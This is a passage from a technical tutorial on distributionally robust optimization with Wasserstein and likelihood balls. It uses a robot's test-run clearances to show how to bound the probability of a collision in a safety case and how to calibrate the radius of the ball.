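A transport plan states how much probability to move from each outcome of the nominal distribution $P$ to each outcome of another distribution $Q$. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of two outcomes, $\hat Z$ and $Z$, where $\hat Z$ follows $P$ and $Z$ follows $Q$. The ground distance $d(z,\hat z)$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability from $\hat z$ to $z$. The type-1 Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

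$$W_1(Q,P) = \inf_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[d(Z,\hat Z)].$$

For the robot, let the ground distance be the difference in clearance, in metres. Moving 1% of the probability from a clearance of 0.2 m to contact gives a Wasserstein distance of $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.002$ m from the original distribution. Moving the same 1% from 2 m to contact gives 0.02 m, ten times as much. The total variation distance is 0.01 in both cases.

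Computer scientists often call $W_1$ the earth mover's distance, because it measures the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the underlying theory to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and Leonid Kantorovich in 1942. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann credit the idea of using the distance for ambiguity sets to Pflug and Wozabal in 2007, and add that researchers long expected these sets to lead to intractable problems.

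The ball of radius $\theta$ contains every $Q$ on the given range with $W_1(Q,P) \le \theta$. The radius has the same units as the ground distance, so a radius of 0.01 m lets the clearance change by up to 1 cm per run on average. Over 1,000 runs the changes can total up to 10 m, and they can all occur in a few runs. The ball is a credal set because it is closed and convex. It is convex because mixing two transport plans gives a plan for the mixture, and the mean distance moved under that plan is the weighted average of the mean distances under the original two.

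The nominal distribution can also be a simplified model. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) considers an insurer that models its reserves as Brownian motion, a continuous random path, because this makes the probability of ruin easy to compute. Real reserves may follow a path of straight lines and jumps, which Brownian motion never produces, so no KL ball around the model contains their distribution. A Wasserstein ball can contain it if the real paths stay close to the Brownian ones.

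### The Lipschitz bound and why it fails for harm events

A loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving an outcome by a distance $d$ never changes the loss by more than $L\,d$. Moving probability at an average cost of $\theta$ then raises the expected loss by at most $L\theta$, so

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\theta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] + \theta L.$$

The robot's clearance loss, 2 m minus the clearance, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its average over the test runs is 0.078 m, so the worst-case expected loss at a radius of 0.01 m is at most 0.078 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.088 m. Lowering the clearances by an average of 1 cm produces exactly this loss, so the bound is exact. In their tutorial, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues state that the formula is exact for every convex loss if the outcomes can take any value.

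The Lipschitz bound can be too pessimistic when the outcome has a limited range. In an example from the same tutorial, the only observation is 0 and the loss is $\max(0, z-1)$. At a radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.1. Distributions in the ball can get arbitrarily close to that value, without reaching it, by moving a tiny probability very far from 0. If the outcome can't exceed 2, the worst distribution puts 5% of the probability at 2, and the expected loss is 0.05.

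For a harm event, the formula gives no useful bound. The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the harm region, so an arbitrarily small movement can change it by 1, which makes the Lipschitz constant and the bound infinite. Every test run was at least 0.2 m from contact, where small movements don't change the loss, but the formula depends on the steepest part of the loss even if no data are near it.

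One remedy is to replace the 0–1 loss with a ramp that lies on or above it. The ramp is 1 at contact and falls linearly to 0 at a clearance of $w$, so its Lipschitz constant is $1/w$. With $w = 0.5$ m, the ramp averages 0.6% over the test runs. At a radius of 0.01 m, the Lipschitz term adds $0.01/0.5 = 2\%$, so the upper probability of contact is at most 2.6%. With $w = 0.2$ m, the ramp averages zero but the Lipschitz term is 5%. The Lipschitz term is the allowance for error that an analyst omits by treating sample averages as exact, and it is larger for a steeper ramp.

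### The dual

For a ball around $N$ data points $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_N$, the worst-case expected loss is

$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P)\le\theta} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\theta + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sup_z\,\bigl[\ell(z) - \lambda\, d(z,\hat z_i)\bigr]\right\}.$$

$\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. At each data point, the inner supremum is the largest value, over all outcomes, of the loss minus the penalty for the outcome's distance from that point.

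Blanchet and Murthy give a short proof that every $\lambda$ yields a valid bound. Take any $Q$ in the ball and a transport plan with an average cost of at most $\theta$. For each pair of outcomes in the plan, write the loss as

$$\ell(z) = \bigl[\ell(z) - \lambda\, d(z,\hat z)\bigr] + \lambda\, d(z,\hat z).$$

The part in brackets is at most the inner supremum at $\hat z$, and the last term averages at most $\lambda\theta$, so adding the two averages gives the bound. A safety case can therefore include $\lambda$ as a certificate, as it can include $\alpha$ for a KL ball, and a reader can check the bound without searching for a better $\lambda$.

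Proving that the best $\lambda$ gives the exact worst case takes more work. Blanchet and Murthy did so for a wide class of transport costs. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, independently proved a similar result and released it within days of theirs. The version in Kuhn and colleagues' survey requires a positive radius, a nominal expected loss above minus infinity, and a loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps. A 0–1 loss meets the last condition if the harm region includes its boundary, as it does when a clearance of exactly 0 counts as contact.

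For a harm event, the only useful way to move run $i$ is to the nearest harmful outcome. If that outcome is at distance $d_i$, the inner supremum is $\max(0,\, 1-\lambda d_i)$, a ramp that falls to zero at a distance of $1/\lambda$ from harm. Minimizing over $\lambda$ therefore selects the ramp that gives the smallest bound. The 0.5 m ramp corresponds to $\lambda = 2$ per metre. The term $\lambda\theta$ is then 2%, the ten runs at 0.2 m contribute $0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.6\%$, and the other runs contribute nothing, so the total is again 2.6%.

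### Spending the budget on the nearest runs

To check that 2.6% is the exact worst case, we can look for a distribution that reaches it. Moving a run only part of the way to contact uses budget without adding harm, and so does moving it beyond the nearest harmful outcome. Each run moved to contact therefore uses $d_i$ of the total budget $\theta N$ and adds $1/N$ to the probability of harm. We can move the most runs by starting with those nearest to harm.

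Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann state this rule as a theorem and credit it to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt. Sort the runs so that $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_N$, and let $j$ be the largest number of runs for which $d_1 + \dots + d_j \le \theta N$. Then

$$\overline P(A) = \frac1N\left(j + \frac{\theta N - (d_1+\dots+d_j)}{d_{j+1}}\right),$$

or 1 if the budget covers every run. The fraction inside the brackets is the part of the next run that the remaining budget can move. Runs that already ended in harm have a distance of zero, so they count in full and use none of the budget.

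| Radius | Budget for 1,000 runs | Runs moved to contact | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 m | 2 m | 10 from 0.2 m | 1.0% |
| 0.01 m | 10 m | 10 from 0.2 m, 16 from 0.5 m | 2.6% |
| 0.05 m | 50 m | 10 from 0.2 m, 40 from 0.5 m, 14 from 2 m | 6.4% |

In the middle row, moving the ten closest runs uses 2 m, and the remaining 8 m is enough to move 16 more runs by 0.5 m each. The resulting distribution has a 2.6% probability of contact, and the dual shows that no other distribution in the ball has a higher one.

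The near approaches strongly affect the bound, especially when the radius is small. If all 1,000 runs had kept a clearance of 2 m, the upper probability at a radius of 0.01 m would be only 0.5%. Each extra millimetre of radius adds 0.5 percentage points to the bound up to a radius of 2 mm, then 0.2 points up to 22 mm, and 0.05 points beyond that. These rates are the optimal values of $\lambda$, which are 5, 2 and 0.5 per metre.

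For radii above 22 mm, the best ramp is $1 - z/2$, the same function that bounded the probability of contact using only the mean clearance. The Wasserstein bound on that probability therefore depends on the data only through the sample mean. At a radius of 0.05 m, it is 6.4%, which an analyst would also get by knowing only that the true mean is at least 1.872 m, 5 cm below the sample mean.

The formula also works in reverse. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann show that the upper probability stays at or below a limit $\varepsilon$ exactly when

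$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{\varepsilon N} d_i \ge \theta,$$

where the sum includes part of a run if $\varepsilon N$ isn't a whole number. The left-hand side is the cost of moving the nearest share $\varepsilon$ of the runs to harm. For the robot, it is 22 mm for a limit of 5%, 2 mm for 1% and 0.2 mm for 1 in 1,000. Meeting the strictest of these limits would require a radius of a fifth of a millimetre, and with 1,000 runs the sampling error alone is likely to be several millimetres.

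This test requires a positive radius. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs had ended in contact and the limit was 1%. The ten smallest distances would all be zero, so at a radius of zero the test would compare 0 with 0 and pass a robot that made contact in 2% of its runs.

### Limiting the average movement or every movement

The type-1 distance limits only the average movement, so a small share of the runs may move a long way. The type-infinity distance limits the movement of every run. A distribution $Q$ is within type-infinity distance $r$ of the data if some plan turns the data into $Q$ without moving any probability further than $r$. The ball of all such distributions is also convex.

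Its worst case is simpler to compute. Kuhn and colleagues show that, on a closed and bounded range, the worst-case expected loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \;\sup_{d(z,\hat z_i)\le r} \ell(z),$$

which replaces the loss in each run with the worst loss within distance $r$ of it. For a harm event, this is the share of runs that came within $r$ of harm.

| Radius | Type 1 | Type infinity |
|---|---|---|
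| 0.01 m | 2.6% | 0% |
| 0.05 m | 6.4% | 0% |
| 0.2 m | 13.9% | 1% |
| 0.5 m | 28.9% | 5% |

At the same radius $r$, the type-infinity bound is never higher than the bound based on average movement, because if no run moves further than $r$, the average movement can't exceed $r$ either. This doesn't make the type-infinity ball the better choice, because the two balls describe different kinds of error, and a radius that is reasonable for one may be far too small for the other.

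Type infinity suits errors with a firm limit. If the analyst's only concern is error from a range sensor that is never off by more than 5 cm, none of the recorded runs can actually have been a contact, and a bound of zero is correct. In machine learning, the same formula describes adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst small alteration of each example.

Type 1 is better for rare, large changes. Suppose in 1 run in 1,000 the robot fails to detect a person it would otherwise have passed at 2 m, and hits them. The type-1 distance between the distributions with and without this fault is 2 mm. The type-infinity distance is at least 1.5 m, because the shares of runs at 0.2 m and 0.5 m stay the same, so some of the probability at 2 m has to move to 0.5 m or closer. A type-infinity ball large enough to include the fault would also let every run at 0.5 m become a contact, and would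 allow many other changes unrelated to the fault.

The type-2 distance, one of the types in between, is the square root of the average squared movement, so it penalizes long moves more heavily than type 1 does. The nearest-first rule still applies, with squared distances and a squared radius. At a radius of 0.05 m, the robot's upper probability is 1.84%, compared with 6.4% for type 1.

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius $r$ allows a share $r$ of the probability to go anywhere and the rest to move by at most $r$. The upper probability of harm is $r$ plus the share of runs within $r$ of harm, up to a maximum of 1. For the robot, this bound is 5% at a radius of 0.05 and 21% at 0.2. Because $r$ is both a distance and a probability, measuring clearance in centimetres would give a different ball.

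### What counts as close to harm

Gao and Kleywegt use photographs to show why it matters that a Wasserstein distance accounts for the distance between outcomes. They describe each image by its histogram of grey levels, from 0 to 255. A poor camera loses contrast, making dark pixels slightly lighter and light ones slightly darker. By KL divergence, the true image is 5.05 from the recorded one, while a pathological image that is almost too dark to read is only 2.33 away. Any KL ball around the recorded image that includes the true image therefore includes the dark one too. By type-1 Wasserstein distance, the true image is much closer than the dark one, because turning the recorded histogram into the true one takes an average shift of 30.7 grey levels per pixel, compared with 84.0 for the dark image.

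A Wasserstein ball has this advantage only if the ground distance reflects how outcomes can really change. If the distance between any two different outcomes is 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, as Kuhn and colleagues point out. Every run without harm is then equally far from harm, so near misses don't affect the bound.

With a single measurement, changing the units doesn't affect the bound as long as the analyst converts the radius too. With several measurements, the units determine how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another. Suppose the robot can also cause harm by tipping over, which happens at a tilt of 20°. In 50 of the runs with a clearance of 2 m, it tilted to 15°, and in all the other runs it stayed level. Let the ground distance be the change in clearance in metres plus the change in tilt.

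If the analyst records tilt in degrees, the tilted runs are 5 units from tipping over but only 2 units from contact. The worst case therefore never involves tipping over, and the upper probability of harm at a radius of 0.01 is still 2.6%. In radians, the same runs are only 0.087 units from tipping over, which makes them the closest to harm of all the runs. The same radius now allows all 50 of them to be moved to harm, along with the ten runs at 0.2 m and about ten level runs, so the change of unit alone raises the upper probability to 7.0%.

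Neither figure is right until someone decides what change in tilt is comparable to a 1 m change in clearance. One reasonable rule is to scale each measurement by how much it typically varies between similar streets. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) sets out a version of the theory that avoids this comparison by using several transport costs, each with its own limit. If the robot's clearance may change by 0.01 m on average and its tilt by 0.1°, the worst case moves 26 runs to contact and tips over 20 of the tilted ones. The upper probability is 4.6% in either unit, but the analyst must now justify two radii.

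A different measurement can also change which runs count as near misses. Suppose the robot was moving at 0.1 m/s in the ten runs at 0.2 m and at 1 m/s in all the others. If the ground distance is the difference in time to contact (clearance divided by speed), the ten runs were 2 seconds from contact and the 40 runs at 0.5 m were half a second away. At a radius of 0.01 s, the worst case moves 20 of those 40 runs to contact and none of the ten, so the upper probability is 2.0%. This isn't directly comparable with the 2.6% for a radius of 0.01 m, because one radius measures time and the other measures distance.

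In Blanchet and Murthy's theory, the cost of moving from one outcome to another can differ from the cost of moving back, so it doesn't have to be a distance in the strict sense. An analyst could assign a low cost to a person stepping closer to the robot and a higher cost to stepping away. As with the radius, the analyst should choose the cost before seeing the bound, since some scaling of it will nearly always make the bound acceptable.

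### Which runs to investigate

The worst-case distribution for a harm event is a list of test runs, each paired with a harmful outcome. Gao and Kleywegt show that if the supremum is attained for $N$ data points, some worst-case distribution has at most $N+1$ outcomes, so at most one run has to be split between two outcomes. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) recommends using worst-case distributions as stress tests and shows how to compute them with a convex program. A KL ball in the original direction is less helpful here, because its worst case only changes how often the recorded outcomes occur.

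At a radius of 0.01 m, the robot's list contains all ten runs at 0.2 m and any 16 of the 40 runs at 0.5 m. Since the choice of 16 is arbitrary, the engineers should look at all 40. They can replay each run in a simulator with the person standing closer by that run's distance, 0.2 m or 0.5 m, and see whether the robot would have hit the person.

If the robot would have made contact, the run is a real precursor of a collision and may point to something the engineers can fix. If the robot would have braked in time, clearance overstates how close the run was to harm. A better ground distance might then be the extra braking delay that would have led to contact. The engineers should compute the new bound from fresh runs, because they chose this distance after studying the original runs.

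An innocent explanation for a run is not enough reason to delete it. Deleting the ten closest runs would lower the bound at a radius of 0.01 m from 2.6% to 2.0% without making the robot any safer.

At a radius of 0.05 m, the list also includes 14 of the 950 runs at the cap, and nothing distinguishes those 14 from the other 936. They represent collisions without any warning in the clearance data, such as those caused by a failure to detect someone. Studying those logs is unlikely to help, and the engineers would learn more by testing the detection system directly.

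### When the calculation is easy

Computing the Wasserstein distance between two given distributions can be hard. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues report that there is probably no efficient general method even when one distribution is uniform on a high-dimensional cube and the other has only two outcomes. The dual avoids this problem because it requires only the inner supremum at each data point, followed by a search for the best $\lambda$.

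For a harm event, the inner supremum requires only the distance from each run to the nearest harmful outcome. If harm means that a weighted sum $a^\top z$ reaches a threshold $b$, and the ground distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, then

$$d_i = \frac{\max(b - a^\top \hat z_i,\, 0)}{\|a\|},$$

where $\|a\|$ is the length of the vector $a$. Suppose that harm means a total stopping distance of at least 1.2 m, and that one run had a reaction distance of 0.3 m and a braking distance of 0.5 m. That run was $0.4/\sqrt2$, or about 0.28 m, from harm. If the ground distance adds up the two changes instead, it was 0.4 m from harm. With several such conditions, any of which counts as harm, the analyst takes the smallest of the distances. If the harm region is convex, finding its nearest point is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can usually solve.

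For other losses, the difficulty of the inner problem depends on the loss's shape. The problem is easy when the loss is concave, because subtracting the transport cost leaves a function whose local maxima are all global maxima. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues extend this to the maximum of several concave functions on a convex range, for which a single convex program gives the exact worst case. Many continuous losses can be approximated by such a maximum, although a good approximation may need many pieces. If the loss is quadratic, the range is unlimited and the ball is of type 2 with straight-line distance, a semidefinite program gives the worst case.

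For a convex loss with an unlimited range, the worst-case expected loss over the ball is exactly the mean loss plus the radius times the Lipschitz constant, but finding that constant can be NP-hard. It is NP-hard even for a loss as simple as a weighted sum of the measurements plus the length of a linear transformation of them, if the ground distance is the largest change in any single measurement.

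The inner supremum is hardest to compute when the loss comes from a complicated simulator or a neural network, because a search may miss the worst outcome and make the bound too low. Suppose the search finds a contact 0.2 m from each of the robot's ten closest runs, but another kind of contact is only 0.1 m away. At a radius of 1 mm, the analyst would report an upper probability of 0.5% when the correct figure is 1%. A valid bound requires a proof that no harmful outcome lies closer than the stated distance. Verification methods for neural networks try to provide such a proof. If the proven distance is shorter than the true one, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid.

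## Setting the radius to cover sampling error

If the 1,000 test runs are independent draws from the distribution the robot will meet in use, then the nominal distribution, which is the record of those runs, can be wrong only because the record is finite. The radius has to cover only this sampling error. A change in conditions after deployment needs a separate allowance.

The analyst should check that the observations are independent before using any formula. If the robot made 20 runs on each of 50 days, and everything that affects collisions stayed the same within a day, the record would hold only 50 independent observations. The 95% limit on the collision rate would then be 5.8% instead of 0.30%.

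### Coverage bounds every loss at once

Let $P_0$ be the true distribution and $\mathcal{P}_N$ an ambiguity set built from $N$ runs. If the set contains $P_0$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, then

$$\Pr\left(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(x,Z)] \le \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}_N}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,Z)] \ \text{ for every decision } x\right) \ge 1-\eta.$$

Kuhn and colleagues omit the proof because it is so short. The supremum is taken over every distribution in the set, so if the set contains $P_0$, the supremum is at least the expected loss under $P_0$. This holds for every $x$ and $\ell$, because whether $P_0$ is in the set doesn't depend on either. The probability that all the inequalities hold is therefore at least the probability that the set contains $P_0$.

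The analyst can look at the data, choose the decision with the lowest worst-case loss, and still quote that loss as an upper bound with $1-\eta$ confidence. This protects against the optimizer's curse, whereas a separate confidence limit for each decision does not.

The guarantee applies to decisions that change the loss but not the distribution of $Z$, such as the clearance at which an alarm should sound. Different controllers produce different distributions of clearance, so a developer who compares 20 controllers needs 20 sets. If each set has 99.75% coverage, all 20 contain their true distributions with probability at least 95%. For a controller with 1,000 clean runs, increasing the coverage from 95% to 99.75% raises the upper limit on the collision rate from 0.30% to 0.60%.

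### A radius for almost any distribution

For Wasserstein balls, the standard radius comes from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. Their result requires a condition on the tails of the distribution. For the type-1 distance, the version that Kuhn and colleagues state assumes that $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\exp(\|Z\|^a)]$ is at most some number $B$ for some $a > 1$, which makes very large outcomes extremely rare. With $d$ measurements per run and enough runs, the ball then has coverage $1-\eta$ if its radius is at least

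$$\theta_N = \left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\eta)}{c_2 N}\right)^{\min\{1/d,\,1/2\}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $a$, $B$ and $d$. The case $d=2$ needs an extra logarithmic factor.

When each run records one measurement, halving the radius takes four times as many runs. When each run records $d > 2$ measurements, the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of runs, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many runs. That is 8 times as many for three measurements and 1,024 times as many for ten.

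For distributions in general, no proof can remove this dependence on the number of measurements. Fournier and Guillin give the example of a uniform distribution on a cube. Suppose each run produces ten measurements between 0 and 1, and divide the ten-dimensional cube into 1,024 smaller cubes with sides of 0.5. After 1,000 runs, about 38% of the small cubes are still empty on average. The true distribution has probability in all of them, and much of it is far from any recorded run, so the Wasserstein distance between the recorded runs and the true distribution must be large. The distance shrinks faster when the outcomes vary less. If only two outcomes are possible, it shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ however many measurements describe them.

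The tail condition holds automatically for the robot, because any distribution on a bounded range satisfies it. For unbounded losses, it is an assumption that data can't confirm. Fournier and Guillin describe heavy-tailed distributions for which $N$ runs have a fixed chance of missing every outcome beyond a certain distance, although outcomes twice as far away have a probability of roughly $1/N$. Moving the missing probability out to those outcomes can account for most of the Wasserstein distance. If the analyst can assume only that some moments are finite, the probability that the ambiguity set misses the true distribution also falls much more slowly as the radius grows.

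Fournier and Guillin don't give numerical values for the constants, although Kuhn and colleagues report that Fournier published explicit ones in 2023. Without numerical constants, the formula gives the rate at which the radius should shrink as the sample grows, but not the radius itself.

### The robot's radius in one dimension

For a single measurement, the analyst can avoid those constants. Let $F$ be the true distribution function of the clearance, so that $F(z)$ is the probability of a clearance of at most $z$, and let $\hat F$ be the recorded share of runs with a clearance of at most $z$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality states that the two differ by more than $t$ anywhere with probability at most $2e^{-2Nt^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

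$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.043.$$

In one dimension, the type-1 Wasserstein distance is the area between the two distribution functions. The clearance runs from 0 to 2 m, so

$$W_1(P_0,\hat P) = \int_0^2 |F(z)-\hat F(z)|\,dz \le 2t \approx 0.086 \text{ m}.$$

A ball of radius 0.086 m around the test data therefore has at least 95% coverage. At that radius, the nearest-first rule turns all 50 near approaches, and some of the runs at 2 m, into contacts. The upper probability of contact is then $(0.078+0.086)/2$, or 8.2%.

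This is about 27 times the exact binomial bound from the collision count, which is $1-0.05^{1/1000}$, or 0.30%.

Part of the difference comes from converting the error in the distribution function into a transport distance. The inequality directly limits the probability of contact to 4.3%, since $\hat F(0)$ is zero and $F(0)$ can exceed it by at most 0.043. The ball limits the total transport but not where the errors occur, so the worst-case distribution can use all of it to increase the probability of contact.

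Most of the rest comes from allowing an error of 0.043 at every clearance. An error that large is plausible near the middle of a distribution, where about half the runs fall at or below a given clearance, but not for an event that never happened in 1,000 runs. The binomial bound shrinks like $1/N$ and the Wasserstein radius like $1/\sqrt N$, so the ratio between the two bounds grows with more testing. After 100,000 clean runs with the same shares of near approaches, the binomial bound would be 0.003% and the Wasserstein bound 2.3%. It would take about 20 million runs to bring the Wasserstein bound down to 0.30%.

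Raising the confidence level loosens the bounds comparatively little. At 99.9% confidence, the radius is 0.123 m, the Wasserstein bound is 10.1%, and the binomial bound is 0.69%. Counting a failure of the binomial bound as certain harm gives an overall bound of 0.79%, compared with 5.3% at 95% confidence.

### What the looser ball buys

The binomial bound applies to only one question, which the analyst has to choose before seeing the runs. The ball of radius 0.086 m can be used for any question about the clearance, including those first raised after the tests. For example, it bounds the average shortfall from 2 m by 0.164 m. If an engineer later decides that the harm from a near miss grows with the square of the shortfall, the same ball gives a bound on that loss.

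Choosing an event after seeing the data makes the binomial bound unreliable. Suppose the sensor recorded a continuous clearance so finely that no two runs gave the same value. The 1,000 recorded values would leave gaps, and the most probable gap would have a true probability of about 0.75% on average. An analyst who picked that gap and applied the bound as if it had been chosen in advance would report an upper limit of 0.30%, which would almost certainly be too low.

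A developer with a short, fixed list of accident types should count accidents instead of using a Wasserstein ball. If the analyst names 100 harm events in advance and bounds the probability of each at 99.95% confidence, all the bounds hold together with probability at least 95%. An event that never occurred in 1,000 runs then has an upper limit of 0.76%, still less than a tenth of the Wasserstein figure. The ball is worth using, despite its looser bounds, when the decision or the loss has not yet been fixed, or when the same set must also allow for changes after deployment.

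### Four radii for one likelihood ball

The reversed KL ball, which contains every $Q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|Q) \le r$, reproduces the binomial bound exactly. After a clean record, its upper probability of contact is $1-e^{-r}$. With $r = \ln(1/\eta)/N$, this becomes

$$1 - e^{-\ln(1/\eta)/N} = 1-\eta^{1/N},$$

the rate at which a clean record has probability $\eta$.

The same radius also works when some runs end in harm. Let $\mathrm{kl}(x,p)$ be the KL divergence of a Bernoulli distribution with rate $x$ from one with rate $p$. If a robot's collision rate is $p$, then for any $x < p$, Chernoff's inequality limits the probability that the observed share of collisions is $x$ or less to at most $e^{-N\,\mathrm{kl}(x,p)}$. The ball's bound on the collision rate is below $p$ only if the observed share $\hat p$ is below $p$ and $\mathrm{kl}(\hat p,p)$ exceeds $r$. This happens with probability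 at most $e^{-Nr} = \eta$. With one collision in 1,000 runs, the ball's bound is 0.57%, and the exact binomial bound is 0.47%.

This argument covers one event. To bound every loss at once, the ball must contain the whole distribution, which takes a larger radius. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) gives the two calibrations in use for $K$ possible outcomes. One relies on the fact that $2N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|P_0)$ approaches a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom as $N$ grows. The other holds at every sample size:

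$$\Pr\left(\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|P_0) > r\right) \le (N+1)^K e^{-Nr}.$$

The table applies both to the robot's four possible clearances at 95% confidence, along with two radii that target less than the whole distribution.

| Radius | Value for 1,000 runs | Upper probability of contact | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(K\ln(N+1)+\ln(1/\eta))/N$ | 0.0306 | 3.0% | Every loss, at any sample size |
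| $3.907/N$ (chi-squared, 3 degrees of freedom) | 0.0039 | 0.39% | Every loss, in large samples |
| $\ln(1/\eta)/N$ | 0.0030 | 0.30% | One event, at any sample size |
| $1.353/N$ (chi-squared, 1 degree of freedom) | 0.0014 | 0.135% | One expected loss, in large samples |

The difference between 3.0% and 0.39% comes mainly from the crude factor $(N+1)^K$. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* also derives the exact coverage at every sample size, so an analyst with few outcomes can use that instead of relying on either figure.

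All these radii require a list of possible outcomes because, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, divergence balls around the data can cover only discrete distributions. An analyst who reduces each run to "contact" or "no contact" avoids this problem but can then bound only the probability of contact.

### When a large-sample radius fails

The last row of the table is wrong for the robot. Suppose the true collision rate is just above 0.135%. The robot then completes 1,000 runs without a collision about 26% of the time, and each time the analyst reports a bound of 0.135%, which is false. The method therefore fails at least 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

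Collecting more runs doesn't make the bound more reliable. With 10,000 clean runs, the radius and the bound are ten times smaller, but a robot whose collision rate is just above the new bound still has a 26% chance of a clean record, because that chance is about $e^{-1.353}$ whatever $N$ is.

The chi-squared limit assumes that the collision rate stays fixed as $N$ grows, so the number of collisions grows too. A rate of 0.135% gives an average of only 1.35 collisions in 1,000 runs, and with so few events the distribution is far from its limit. A safety case should therefore not use a large-sample radius for a harm that appears in the data only a few times or not at all.

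### Calibrating for one loss

Large-sample radii are much more useful for losses that the data describe well. The 1.353/N radius comes from empirical likelihood, a method the statistician Art Owen developed from 1988. It measures how far the data must be reweighted for the quantity of interest to reach its true value. The ball needs to contain only some distribution that gives that quantity its true value. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* notes that such a ball can keep the statistical guarantee with little or no chance of containing the true distribution.

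Kuhn and colleagues report that Lam used this approach to calibrate likelihood balls for the best achievable expected loss, and that Duchi and co-workers extended it to other divergences. As the sample grows, the intervals' coverage converges to the stated level, provided that the problem satisfies certain smoothness conditions. For the robot's average shortfall in clearance, a radius of 1.353/N gives a bound of 0.097 m, compared with 0.164 m for the Wasserstein ball with full coverage. The approximation is reasonable here because the tests included 50 near approaches, though a rare failure that never appeared in them could still make it inaccurate.

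Wasserstein profile inference, which Blanchet and co-workers developed, applies the same idea to transport. The analyst measures how far the runs must move before the quantity of interest takes its true value. After 1,000 runs, the one-sided 95% error in the mean clearance is about 1.8 cm, and lowering every clearance by 1.8 cm lowers the mean by the same amount. A radius of 1.8 cm therefore covers the error in the mean, although covering the whole distribution by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality takes 8.6 cm. The radius shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, but the guarantee again holds only in the limit of large $N$.

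#### Finite samples without the cost of dimension

Some methods target one loss and still hold at every sample size. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality is an example. If a loss ranges from 0 to $M$ and has sample mean $\bar\ell$ and sample variance $V$, its true mean is, with probability at least $1-\eta$, no more than

$$\bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\eta)}{N}} + \frac{7M\ln(2/\eta)}{3(N-1)}.$$

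The first two terms together equal the worst case over a chi-squared ball of radius $2\ln(2/\eta)/N$, as long as the reweighting gives no outcome a negative probability. Kuhn and colleagues explain that Duchi and Namkoong used this link to give chi-squared balls a finite-sample guarantee.

A ramp that is 1 at contact and falls to 0 at a clearance of 0.5 m lets the analyst apply the inequality to contact. If the analyst chose this ramp before the tests, the three terms are 0.60%, 0.51% and 0.86%, so the probability of contact is at most 2.0%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of measurements per run. The last term can't be dropped, because without it the 0–1 loss for contact would have a bound of zero.

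In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gao (2020) obtained comparable results for Wasserstein distance and described them as the first finite-sample guarantee for generic Wasserstein problems that avoids the curse of dimensionality. The radius shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/2}$. The argument starts from a transport inequality, which limits how far apart two distributions can be in Wasserstein distance when their KL divergence is small. For a fixed decision, the true expected loss is then at most the sample average plus a penalty for how steeply the loss varies. Gao extends this bound from one decision to all of them by using a measure of the complexity of the family of losses.

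These assumptions exclude the robot's harm event. The 0–1 loss is flat at every recorded clearance, so a penalty based on its slope there would be zero, and the formula would return the naive estimate. To use Gao's approach, an analyst should bound the ramp instead of the 0–1 loss.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) uses the problem's losses to define the ambiguity set. It proves a bound for a single decision, then covers the space of decisions with finitely many representatives. The set's radius can shrink like $N^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors. With many decision variables, the cover can require many representatives. Kuhn and colleagues note that the number of points in a simple grid grows exponentially with the dimension.

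If the loss depends on only one combination of the measurements, the problem is one-dimensional. For example, if harm depends on the sum of the robot's reaction and braking distances, and that sum has a known range, the analyst can record the sum and apply the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to it. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough for linear models in general. For a loss that depends on $k > 2$ combinations, Kuhn and colleagues report a rate of $N^{-1/k}$.

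The rate $N^{-1/2}$ is also the boundary between two regimes, a finding Kuhn and colleagues credit to Blanchet and Shapiro. If the radius shrinks faster, it soon becomes negligible next to the sampling error, and the robust solution behaves like one that ignores ambiguity. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the shape of the set dominates the result.

### Fixing the rate at which errors vanish

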